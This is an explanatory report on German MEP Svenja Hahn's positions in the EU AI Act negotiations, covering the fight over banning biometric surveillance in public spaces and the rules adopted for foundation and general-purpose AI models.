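# Svenja Hahn's positions on biometric surveillance and innovation in the EU AI Act negotiations

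## Hahn's role and the law under negotiation

Svenja Hahn is a German politician of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) and has been a member of the European Parliament since 2019. She helped negotiate the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, for Renew Europe, the Parliament's group of liberals and centrists. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Hahn wanted a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces, meaning the use of AI to recognise people by their faces or other bodily features. She also wanted lighter rules for companies that build or use AI.

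Hahn sits on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection and on the trade committee. She was also Renew's coordinator on the Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to *Svenja Hahn MEP*, her profile at the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC). A coordinator represents a political group when a committee settles its procedure and chooses who will write its reports. The special committee had no say over the text of the AI Act. It began work in September 2020 to explore the impact of AI, and its main product was a report that it adopted on 22 March 2022 (Pingen 2022, *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*).

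Hahn reached her highest party offices after the negotiations. The Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe (ALDE), a European party that unites national liberal parties, elected her president on 6 October 2024 at a congress in Estoril, Portugal (ALDE Party, 2024). She had been one of its vice-presidents since 2022. Delegates re-elected her in Vienna on 4 July 2026 (Devereux, 2026, *Newly elected ALDE Party Bureau ready to get to work*). She has also been a federal vice-president of the FDP since 2025, according to her profile at the Brussels think tank Bruegel (*Svenja Hahn*). Hahn negotiated the AI Act as a first-term member of Renew Europe, the parliamentary group in which ALDE's members sit with other centrists.

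### Rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote, must then agree on the same text. A parliamentary committee works through the proposal first. One of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the report with Parliament's amendments and later leads the talks with the Council. The other political groups monitor that work through shadow rapporteurs. Under the European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023), each group may name one per report to follow its progress and seek compromises in the committee on the group's behalf.

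A shadow rapporteur negotiates at two stages. In committee, she bargains over amendments with the rapporteur and the other shadows. Like any committee member, she can table amendments, and she represents a group whose votes the rapporteur may need for a majority. The second stage is the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on the final content of a law. Parliament's delegations at first included only the committee chair and the rapporteur, according to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025). By the time of the AI Act, the rules let every political group send a shadow. The negotiating team also had to receive documents for discussion at least 48 hours in advance, or 24 in urgent cases.

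However, a shadow rapporteur cannot settle the outcome. The rapporteur leads the negotiating team, the committee's chair or a vice-chair presides over it, and no shadow has a veto. Once the negotiators reach a deal, the committee accepts or rejects it in a single vote, by a majority of the votes cast, and then the full Parliament votes. Members may in principle still propose amendments at this point, but Del Monte notes that adopting any of them would force a new negotiation with the Council. A shadow also cannot guarantee her group's votes, because members vote freely and may not accept binding instructions.

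The AI Act had two rapporteurs. At first, the internal market committee was provisionally the only committee responsible for the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence act*, an early briefing, lists Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), as sole rapporteur and Hahn as Renew's shadow. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs later became jointly responsible, and its rapporteur was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from Hahn's group. In the final list of negotiators, reproduced in Madiega (2021), *Artificial intelligence act*, five groups had two shadows each, while S&D and Renew, which each supplied a rapporteur, had one. Hahn was Renew's only shadow, but Tudorache, as rapporteur, was the group's more senior negotiator.

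A "Renew position" was therefore never Hahn's alone. Tudorache, as rapporteur, had the stronger formal role, and he had chaired the special committee on which Hahn was coordinator. He also had to hold together a majority of the whole Parliament, while Hahn was free to speak as a liberal. Their comments on the May 2023 committee vote in Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023) reflect this difference. Tudorache described the text as "supported by all major political groups". Hahn claimed that it bore "a clear liberal handwriting" and set it against the wishes of conservatives and the left.

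Hahn and Tudorache were both concerned with rights and with business. She wanted the surveillance ban, and he was worried about companies from the start. In Science|Business' *EU’s artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* (2021), which appeared two weeks after the Commission's proposal, he called for a line-by-line check of the text to avoid a heavy burden on innovators. When Parliament adopted the law in March 2024, their emphasis differed. Tudorache spoke of fundamental values and human control of technology, while Hahn spoke of innovation by European companies and said she had wanted more of it. The group's own list of achievements, in Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2024), is broader than hers. It includes regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes in which companies test AI systems with an authority's guidance before sale), stronger enforcement, a ban on predictive policing and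 rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hahn may not have fought for every item on that list.

Trilogues make it even harder to credit a clause to one person. The negotiators share a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Staff handle most of the technical points, and the politicians bargain over the rest in separate meetings. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing what the parties said. Del Monte cites an EU court ruling that the duty to report back to the committee does not make up for this lack of transparency, because there are no detailed and uniform minutes. Outsiders can compare Parliament's text with the final law to see what survived, but they depend largely on the accounts of negotiators, including Hahn, to learn who defended what.

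### What the Act regulates

The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It sets obligations according to the risk an AI system poses and bans the practices in the highest risk category. One banned practice is social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them unfairly because of the score. The dispute over biometric surveillance was largely about how much of it to ban, and with what exceptions.

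The Act allows high-risk systems only if the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and the user meet listed duties. In the Commission's proposal, this category covered systems for recruitment, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, migration and law enforcement, according to Foo's March 2022 Reuters report, *EU rules must focus on AI benefits not curbs, lawmaker says*. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for instance, must manage the product's risks, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The proposal also set fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking its rules, so the definition of high-risk mattered a great deal to businesses.

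Some systems below that level carry only transparency duties. A company that offers a chatbot, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Most other software, such as a spam filter, poses minimal risk, and the Act adds no obligations for it.

The categories above all depend on what a system is for. That approach suits a tool for sorting job applications better than a model that can write letters, answer medical questions and produce computer code. During the negotiations the legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can be used for many tasks. In its 2023 text, the Parliament used the term "foundation models" instead. As Madiega explains, all general-purpose models fall under specific rules, and stricter requirements apply to those with "high-impact capabilities" that could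 pose a systemic risk. These rules were not in the 2021 proposal, and Hahn had to take a position on them midway through the negotiations.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. In March 2022 observers still expected both the Parliament and the Council to settle their positions by the end of that year. The Council did so in December 2022, and the Parliament about six months later.

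On 11 May 2023, the internal market and civil liberties committees adopted their joint report by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament followed on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, dates the first trilogue to that evening.

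Between the vote and that meeting, Tudorache asked the chamber to refer the text back to the committees for negotiation, and it agreed, according to the minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The amendments that the whole Parliament had adopted then became the negotiators' mandate. The mandate is more often a committee's report. Del Monte counts 187 committee mandates and 93 plenary mandates at first reading in the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024. The full chamber had therefore backed the text that Hahn and her colleagues took into the talks, including its ban on biometric surveillance. This strengthened their negotiating position but did not oblige the Council to accept any of the text.

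The parties met in June, July, September and October 2023, according to a European Parliament progress report (2023). The Brussels news service Agence Europe reported that they reached a political deal shortly before midnight on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. The two committees approved the result on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The plenary vote on 13 March was 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* file history dates the Council's final approval to 21 May. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force in August.

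In each of the four votes in Parliament, between 80 and 85 percent of the members taking part voted in favour. These margins are weak evidence of members' views on the disputed points, because the political groups had already bargained over those in committee. By 2024, a member who disliked one part of the deal could in practice only accept or reject the whole.

In 2026 Hahn was again Renew's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee, this time for the AI Omnibus, a law that delays and simplifies some of the Act's duties. As before, another Renew member worked on the law in the civil liberties committee, where Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* names the Irishman Michael McNamara as rapporteur. Parliament gave the Omnibus its final approval in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green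 light to simplification of EU rules*.

### Hahn's two aims

Hahn stated both of her aims more than a year before the Parliament had a position. On 22 March 2022, the day the special committee adopted its report, she told Foo that "the whole regulation needs to be innovation friendly" and should leave out matters covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. She wanted better definitions of AI and of the types of risk. She complained that some people focused on prohibitions and neglected the benefits, but she favoured prohibiting biometric surveillance and social scoring.

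Three weeks later, in an interview with eco, the German internet industry association (*The Parliamentary View*, 2022), Hahn presented the two aims as a single liberal position. She said conservatives were spreading "surveillance fantasies" about public spaces, while parts of the left wanted to regulate AI applications down to the smallest detail. She favored narrow framework laws that left room for innovation and protected civil rights.

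## The ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing them with a database. In real-time identification, software checks people against a list of wanted persons as they pass a camera, for instance at a station entrance. Retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post" identification, uses recordings. An officer might search a police database for a face from last week's footage of a robbery. Hahn called both "biometric surveillance", but the legislators treated them differently from the start.

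### Hahn's case

Hahn opposed biometric surveillance in public spaces on civil rights grounds and cited China as an example. Speaking for Renew in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, she said that the risk of AI always lies in how people apply it. She called facial recognition very practical for unlocking a phone, but said that using it to watch public spaces was something "we know from China" and had no business in the European Union (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). A month earlier, in a statement published by the ALDE Party (2023), she had said that such surveillance "has no place in a liberal democracy".

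This argument is about the power of the state and does not depend on how well the software works. But it does not explain why a narrow exception, supervised by a judge, should lead to Chinese conditions. Other members addressed that point more directly in the same debate. Marcel Kolaja asked colleagues to picture the worst politician in their country in control of such a system. Rob Rooken warned that exceptions would begin with terrorists and missing children and then spread to other suspects. Rooken belonged to the right-wing ECR group and opposed both live and retrospective identification, so Hahn's talk of "conservative surveillance wishes" was too broad.

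Hahn did not object to police use of AI as such. Parltrack's *9 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2020/2016(INI)* (2020) lists the amendments she tabled in June 2020 to the internal market committee's opinion on AI in criminal law. One new paragraph called for training national authorities to use AI responsibly in criminal matters. Another accepted statistical calculations as an aid at probation hearings, provided that decision-makers knew about the biases in them. She also amended a paragraph on limiting the monitoring of individuals to "criminal suspects and court approved surveillance", though Parltrack does not show which words she added and which she deleted.

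It is less clear whether Hahn also wanted to ban retrospective identification. She publicly demanded a ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces, which could cover it. But she praised a Parliament text that let police search recordings in cases of serious crime, and in January 2024 she protested when similar limits disappeared. She most likely wanted live identification banned outright and retrospective identification limited to serious crimes under a judge's control.

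### The case for exceptions

The European People's Party (EPP), the Parliament's large centre-right group, wanted police to be able to use live biometric identification for a few urgent purposes. Its member Jeroen Lenaers argued in the June 2023 debate that speed matters because 76 percent of the abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. He asked for an exception to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and pursue serious criminals, and he called the Commission's original proposal balanced because it included such exceptions.

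Lenaers's argument against a total ban is strong, because a search of recordings that starts the next day would come too late for a child who will be killed within three hours. However, his figure covers only children who were killed, and it does not show how many of them a camera network would have found in time. A live search for one child also requires software that scans every face passing the cameras, and the authorities must have that equipment in place before the emergency.

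Some of his opponents also argued poorly. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, recalled a Pentagon test in which AI failed to detect any of eight soldiers, some of whom somersaulted or used cardboard boxes. He concluded that people who want to hide from such systems will succeed and the innocent will suffer. But the system in that test was designed to detect human figures, not match faces. Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, made a stronger objection. He said no one had proved that these cameras made citizens safer, while there was proof of errors and discrimination, particularly against women, children and people who are not white.

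Several governments shared the EPP's view. France considered facial recognition necessary for public safety, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*. The article also cites a draft in which governments sought to let police use live identification against a "substantial threat" to critical infrastructure, a much broader exception than one for kidnapped children.

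### From a partial ban to a full one

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned police from using live biometric identification in public spaces, except in cases such as the search for kidnapping victims or suspects in serious crimes. It classed retrospective identification as high-risk and so would have allowed it under conditions.

In October 2021, Parliament called for a ban on mass biometric surveillance in a resolution on AI in policing, which it adopted by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (Pingen, 2021). Some EPP members had tried to remove the call for a ban, but Parliament rejected their amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. The resolution was not binding, and that majority was not yet secure for the AI Act, because Tudorache, Renew's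 rapporteur, opposed a full ban in early 2022 and saw a legitimate role for facial recognition in law enforcement.

Tudorache had changed his mind by September 2022, because Renew had looked at possible exemptions for the police and concluded that it would be very difficult to control them and hold anyone accountable. He told Politico, whose report Biometric Update summarises, that "the mood has changed" and that most of his group now supported a ban. Renew was the third-largest group, and its support, together with that of the Social Democrats and Greens, gave a full ban a majority. Hahn had favoured a full ban since at least March, so her group moved towards her position, though Tudorache did not credit her with the shift.

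The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 banned live identification in publicly accessible spaces without exceptions. It also banned retrospective identification, except where police needed it to prosecute serious crimes and a judge had authorised it, according to *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023). An EPP amendment to restore exceptions for live use failed. Vitanov had complained that it would make the agreed bans meaningless, and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens had urged the EPP to respect the compromise the groups had reached in committee.

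### The Council's demands and the December deal

A list of changes that the Council put forward in the last trilogue shows what the governments wanted. The German news site netzpolitik.org published the list, and Henning reproduces it in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*. Under the proposal, police could use live identification to look for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people in connection with 19 types of crime. The crimes ranged from terrorism and murder to computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, and had to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge would authorise each use, but in urgent cases police could start first and apply within 48 hours.

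The Council wanted much less control over the use of biometric systems on recordings. Police would have to notify two supervisory authorities that they were using a retrospective system, and the system would have to meet the high-risk rules. The Council's proposal did not require a judge's approval or limit use to serious crimes. The Council also wanted to let authorities use biometric data to sort people by traits such as ethnicity, religion or political opinion where those traits had a direct link to a specific crime.

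Parliament's negotiators were divided. Henning, drawing on reporting by Euractiv, writes that Tudorache and the leader of the Social Democrat group, Iratxe García Pérez, supported the Council's demands for a time, while Benifei resisted. Parliament's side eventually responded with its own list, which contained more bans. Agence Europe nevertheless judged that the Council had the advantage on security, since it got the full ban on live identification dropped.

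"We succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance," Hahn said in a statement the next morning, according to Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), but a complete ban on real-time identification had not been possible against "massive headwind from the member states". She added that the member states had wanted to use the technology "as unregulated as possible" and that only the German government had called for a ban. She did not mention the wavering on Parliament's own side.

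Both halves of her statement can be true if mass surveillance means scanning crowds continuously without a specific reason. Her critics doubted that the exceptions were narrow enough to prevent even that. Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer pointed out that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences. His *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* argued that the authorities could therefore justify permanent surveillance of any public space. That is a worst case, because the Act requires limits on the time, place and persons covered by each use. How much protection these limits give depends on how strictly the courts apply them.

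### The dispute over the written text

Hahn's tone changed in January 2024, when she called the law's written text an "attack on civil rights" that could allow "irresponsible and disproportionate" use of biometric identification, of a kind otherwise known only from authoritarian states such as China. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* relays these remarks from a Politico report. The text was a full draft that the Council had completed on 22 December, two weeks after the deal. Hahn blamed Spain, which held the Council's presidency at the time and negotiated for the governments. According to Table.Media (2024), she found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish had secured a text that departed from the trilogue agreement on crucial points.

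Her complaint concerned retrospective identification. Negotiators had said in December that the deal would let police search recordings only for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. *EU: draft law promoting facial recognition* (Bodoky, 2024) describes a leaked draft that no longer contained a list of crimes and required only some link to a criminal offence. Under this draft, police could apply for authorisation up to 48 hours after starting a search. They needed none for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" on the basis of objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

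That last exception is broad because police often search recordings when they have a face but no name. By the time they need a judge's approval for further searches, the software has already identified the person. Hahn told netzpolitik.org, whose interview Bodoky summarises, that police could now use facial recognition even for minor infractions. She also objected that the draft did not specify when a search counts as retrospective. If a delay of a few minutes is enough, police can identify people almost live despite the ban on live identification. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, added that the relevant offences differ between countries and could include abortion in Poland.

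The civil society coalition Reclaim Your Face thought the Spanish presidency had changed the deal after it was reached. Its statement, in La Quadrature du Net's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, accused the negotiators of gutting the limit on retrospective use in "technical" talks, although Spanish representatives had promised that nothing substantive would change. Breyer noted that the draft fell short of Parliament's press release. The presidency's account, in the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), presents the text as a faithful update following the political agreement, with the January work confined to aligning the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Bodoky notes that the Council's announcement of the deal had not mentioned the limit to serious crimes. Parliament's side clearly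 believed it had won that limit. Without public minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether the Council had agreed to it in the same terms.

### The adopted articles

The rules on retrospective identification are in Article 26(10) of the final law, largely unchanged from the leaked version. Article 5(1)(h) contains the ban on live identification and its exceptions. The table compares both provisions with Parliament's mandate, which Hahn had said met her call for a ban, and with the Council's list.

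| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's demands, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the live ban binds | Everyone | Police | Police |
| Exceptions for live use | None | Certain victims, threats to life or of terrorism, 19 types of crime | The same purposes, plus missing persons; 16 types of crime |
| Deadline for approval in urgent live cases | Not applicable | 48 hours | 24 hours |
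| Grounds for retrospective police searches | Serious crimes | No specific limit | A link to any criminal offence, a threat of one, or a missing person |
| Approval for retrospective searches | A judge, in advance | None, only notification | A judge or an administrative authority, up to 48 hours later; none to identify a suspect for the first time |

Hahn did not get a full ban on live biometric identification, but Parliament obtained tighter conditions on its use. The list of crimes that can justify it no longer includes computer crime, arson or trafficking in cultural goods. Live identification is also illegal in any country that has not passed a law permitting it, and governments may adopt stricter rules than the Act's.

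The final rules on identifying people in recordings are closer to the Council's demands than to Parliament's text, although the Council had to accept an authorisation procedure and a ban on untargeted searches. Police also may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the software's output alone. According to Biometric Update, Hahn objected that the law let police use retrospective recognition without court approval. This is accurate for the first identification of a suspect, but the Act requires approval for other targeted searches in an investigation, though not always from a court.

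EDRi and Amnesty International criticised the December deal before the full text was public. EDRi acknowledged that the conditions for live use were narrower than governments had sought, but called the deal "mostly a shell of the AI law Europe really needs". Amnesty called the failure to ban facial recognition fully a "hugely missed opportunity". It had asked for more than Hahn had. Its *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* calls for a ban on developing, selling and exporting the technology for identification, by companies as well as states. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) adds that by listing exceptions in which police may use live recognition, the law may make the systems themselves seem legitimate.

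### Germany's position

Hahn's claim that only Germany had called for a ban needs qualifying. Her own party, the FDP, governed there with the Social Democrats and Greens. In their 2021 coalition agreement, the three parties rejected biometric recording for surveillance and promised to protect anonymity in public spaces, in a passage quoted in Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023). They also wrote that European law should rule out biometric recognition in public spaces.

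In a November 2022 position paper for the negotiations in Brussels, the German government opposed live identification by police but insisted that officers should be able to search existing images. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that Digitalcourage, the civil rights group that published the position paper, accused the government of breaking its coalition promise. Germany had also lobbied to take the authorities' use of AI out of the Act and regulate it in a separate law. The Council unanimously adopted its position in December 2022, with exceptions for live use, so Germany agreed to a text that fell short of its own stated aim.

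Germany's vote for a compromise does not prove that it had abandoned its objection to live identification, and Hahn may well have seen Germany press the point in the talks. Other evidence fits her account of the resistance. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) uses internal documents to describe a successful lobbying effort by governments, led by France, for freedom to monitor public spaces. But the German government wanted to ban only live identification, so it was on the other side from Hahn in the January dispute, which was about recordings.

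The Act allowed Germany to adopt stricter rules. In March 2024, AlgorithmWatch (2024) published an open letter urging members of the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany. The coalition instead proposed a law allowing police to run facial searches, but it failed in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, according to the Bundestag's research services. Ministry drafts with a similar purpose followed in 2025 under the next government.

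The Act also forbids facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, which may obstruct such plans. A Bundestag motion by the Left party cites an expert report, commissioned by AlgorithmWatch, which found that police have no practical way to match faces against online images without building a database.

### The law in use

The exceptions soon caused a dispute in the Czech Republic too. The interior ministry wanted courts to be able to authorise live recognition at an airport for "predefined categories of persons", although the Act requires approval to be for a specific person. Reclaim Your Face argues that this would let a system from 2018 run much as before and remove the control that the Act introduced.

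Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned march. Attendance is a petty offence punished by a fine, far less serious than the crimes for which the Act permits live identification. If Hungarian police ran the software live, they would break Article 5(1)(h), which had applied since February 2025. If they worked from recordings, the safeguards of Article 26(10) did not yet protect the marchers, because they are among the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026 before the AI Omnibus delayed them. Whether the scheme is legal under the Act therefore depends heavily on how soon after filming the police run a search. To prevent evasion, the Act treats searches made after a short delay as live, but it does not set a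 limit in minutes or hours, a gap Hahn had objected to in January 2024.

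## Rules for foundation models and general-purpose AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their use, which did not fit general-purpose models. The developer of a large language model cannot know whether a customer will use it to build a recruitment tool or a quiz for schoolchildren. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 forced legislators to decide whether to regulate only the finished products or also impose duties on the developers of the underlying models.

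Lawmakers were poorly prepared for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The 108-page proposal contained the word "chatbot" only once, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's spring 2023 Reuters report, *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. In February 2023, Tudorache still did not expect the Act to cover generative AI in any depth. Two months later, he and Benifei proposed that developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data, and a small group of members agreed on rules for the models within 11 days. They rejected a stricter proposal from Axel Voss, a German EPP member, to make developers ask rights holders for permission first.

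Hahn and other negotiators signed an open letter that April urging companies to make their models safe, deal more openly with regulators and keep control of the AI they were building (Tudorache, Benifei and colleagues, 2023). So she accepted early on that developers of powerful models had responsibilities of their own.

### Hahn's "quality standards"

Hahn did not want the law to ban such models or classify all of them as high-risk. She told Reuters that people inside and outside Parliament had called for one or the other, and she praised the compromise for setting transparency and quality requirements instead. After the committee vote in May, she credited this choice to "liberal pressure" in a statement published by the ALDE Party. In June she again called it a liberal success, in remarks quoted in Martens-Preiss's *Safe and innovative AI rules*.

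Hahn's claim about liberal pressure is hard to confirm. Tudorache said in the June plenary debate that there had been "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on the model rules, according to the European Parliament's record. The rejected demand on copyright came from a conservative, which does not fit Hahn's view of over-regulation as a left-wing project.

Hahn said in the same debate that risk always lies in how people apply AI. This is a good argument against a blanket high-risk label, which would impose the same duties on the model behind a quiz as on one that screens job applicants. Taken literally, it is also an argument against any duties on models, but Hahn supported some.

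She gave a more practical reason in December, saying that small and medium-sized companies building on systems such as ChatGPT should not face unnecessary burdens. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, had explained in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that a small firm cannot guarantee that the developer of a model it buys managed risks and quality properly, so it would depend on the developer's good faith. The association wanted developers of the most advanced models to carry a fair share of the duties. Concern for small firms is therefore a reason to regulate developers, possibly quite strictly.

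In July 2023 Hahn sounded more cautious about binding rules. On the eve of a plenary debate on generative AI, she called a code of conduct with the G7 countries "a starting point for more cooperation instead of falling for over-regulation" (Renew Europe's *International cooperation is key for the development of Generative AI* (2023)). She may have meant the code to supplement the Act internationally, as she described the Act in the same statement as a blueprint for other countries. Benifei had warned in June that no such code could replace binding rules.

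### What Parliament asked of developers

Article 28b of Parliament's June 2023 text set out the duties for foundation models. Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

Before selling a foundation model, the developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to check its training data for bias, meet performance and cybersecurity standards, and limit energy use. The developer would have had to give documentation and instructions to companies building on the model, and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have had to tell people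 that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training.

These duties applied to the models' developers, not their users, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains. A user could still have duties under other articles, for instance if its own product was high-risk.

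Hahn's phrase "quality standards" understates the requirements of Article 28b. Many of them resembled those for high-risk systems, although foundation models would not have needed the formal assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale. The law firm Fieldfisher called the duties "extremely far-reaching". In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, it judged that models such as GPT-3 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the text had already been law. However, developers of existing models would have had time to adapt before the rules took effect.

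### The French, German and Italian paper

After the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for only the most powerful models. So Parliament gave up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter regulation of these models (Bareis, 2023).

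The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems and not in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's abilities and limits. The card might give the model's size, its intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A public body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but governments could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches. The three governments also opposed separate tiers for weaker and stronger models.

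Their objection to "un-tested norms" had some basis, since members of Parliament had worked out the core of their rules in 11 days. But a developer that published a vague model card would have risked little for years. Tudorache had argued in June that hoping companies would regulate themselves was not enough to protect citizens. He noted that millions of smaller companies and hundreds of millions of people might use these models, so a fault in one could affect many products.

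Hahn's party, the FDP, helped shape the German position. Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs, was "very pleased" with the agreement with France and Italy and said that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology, according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). But his ministry shared responsibility with the Green-run economy ministry, whose state secretary, Franziska Brantner, also defended the proposal, so it was the German government's position and not just the FDP's.

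Hahn's view of the paper is not on record. Its main premise closely resembles what she told the plenary in June, and its codes of conduct resemble the one she recommended in July. But she had defended a Parliament text with binding duties, and in December she welcomed a deal that included them. Parliament rejected the three governments' proposal, and a meeting of the shadow rapporteurs planned for 20 November did not take place, Table.Media reported.

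### The December deal

The negotiators settled on two levels of duties. The basic level, in Article 53 of the Act, applies to general-purpose AI models. The developer must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also provide information about the model to companies that want to build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The copyright policy must respect opt-outs by rights holders who don't want their works used for text and data mining.

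Developers of open models do not have to provide the two sets of documentation if they release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters, the numerical values it learned in training. They must still provide the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

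Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would put it above the threshold. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops.

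Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Until European standards exist, these developers may rely on codes of practice to show compliance, according to Parliament's announcement of the deal.

The general duties are much lighter than those in Article 28b. Most developers no longer have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data for bias or register their models. The documentation for other companies is similar to the model cards that the three governments wanted, but it is legally required. The governments also failed to prevent a second tier.

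### A small firm with a bought model

Hahn welcomed the agreement as "extremely important for European companies to be able to build safe systems". In the statement published by Renew Europe, she said smaller companies that integrate systems such as ChatGPT "won't be hassled by unnecessary regulatory burdens". Whether they avoid such burdens depends on what they build.

A firm with 15 employees might buy access to a large language model and use it to rank job applications. Article 53 entitles the firm to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, its intended tasks, how to integrate it and what kind of data the developer used. The developer may protect its trade secrets and does not have to hand over the training data. It also does not have to show that the model ranks men and women fairly, because that depends partly on how the firm uses it.

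The firm does not have to document how someone else trained the model or publish a summary of the training content. This is usually true even if it trains the model further on old job applications. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and a firm of this size would hardly ever use that much.

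But the European Commission confirms that software that sorts CVs is high-risk, so the firm must manage the risks of its own product, document it and provide for human oversight. It must also test the tool's accuracy, keep records, assess whether the tool complies before selling it, and watch for problems afterwards. The firm can use the developer's information for this work, but it must still meet these duties.

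If the firm chooses an open model below the threshold, it may have to do more itself, because Article 53 does not require the developer to give it documentation. In interviews for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), providers of high-risk systems reported difficulty getting the information they needed, particularly with open-source models.

Hahn's claim is right about duties for the model, and it fits a firm that uses the same model to draft newsletters. It is misleading for the recruitment firm, whose main burden comes from how the product is used. Article 28b would probably have helped this firm more than the final deal does, since the developer would have had to look for bias before the firm bought the model.

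### Too weak or too heavy?

In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) called the general duties "extremely toothless" because they covered little beyond transparency and copyright. He argued mainly that correcting a fault once in the model is cheaper than correcting it in a thousand products. He cited an estimate that compliance would make up about 1 percent of total development costs, even for advanced models somewhat below the threshold. That figure undermines the claim that model rules would cripple European developers, but it was estimated before any company had complied.

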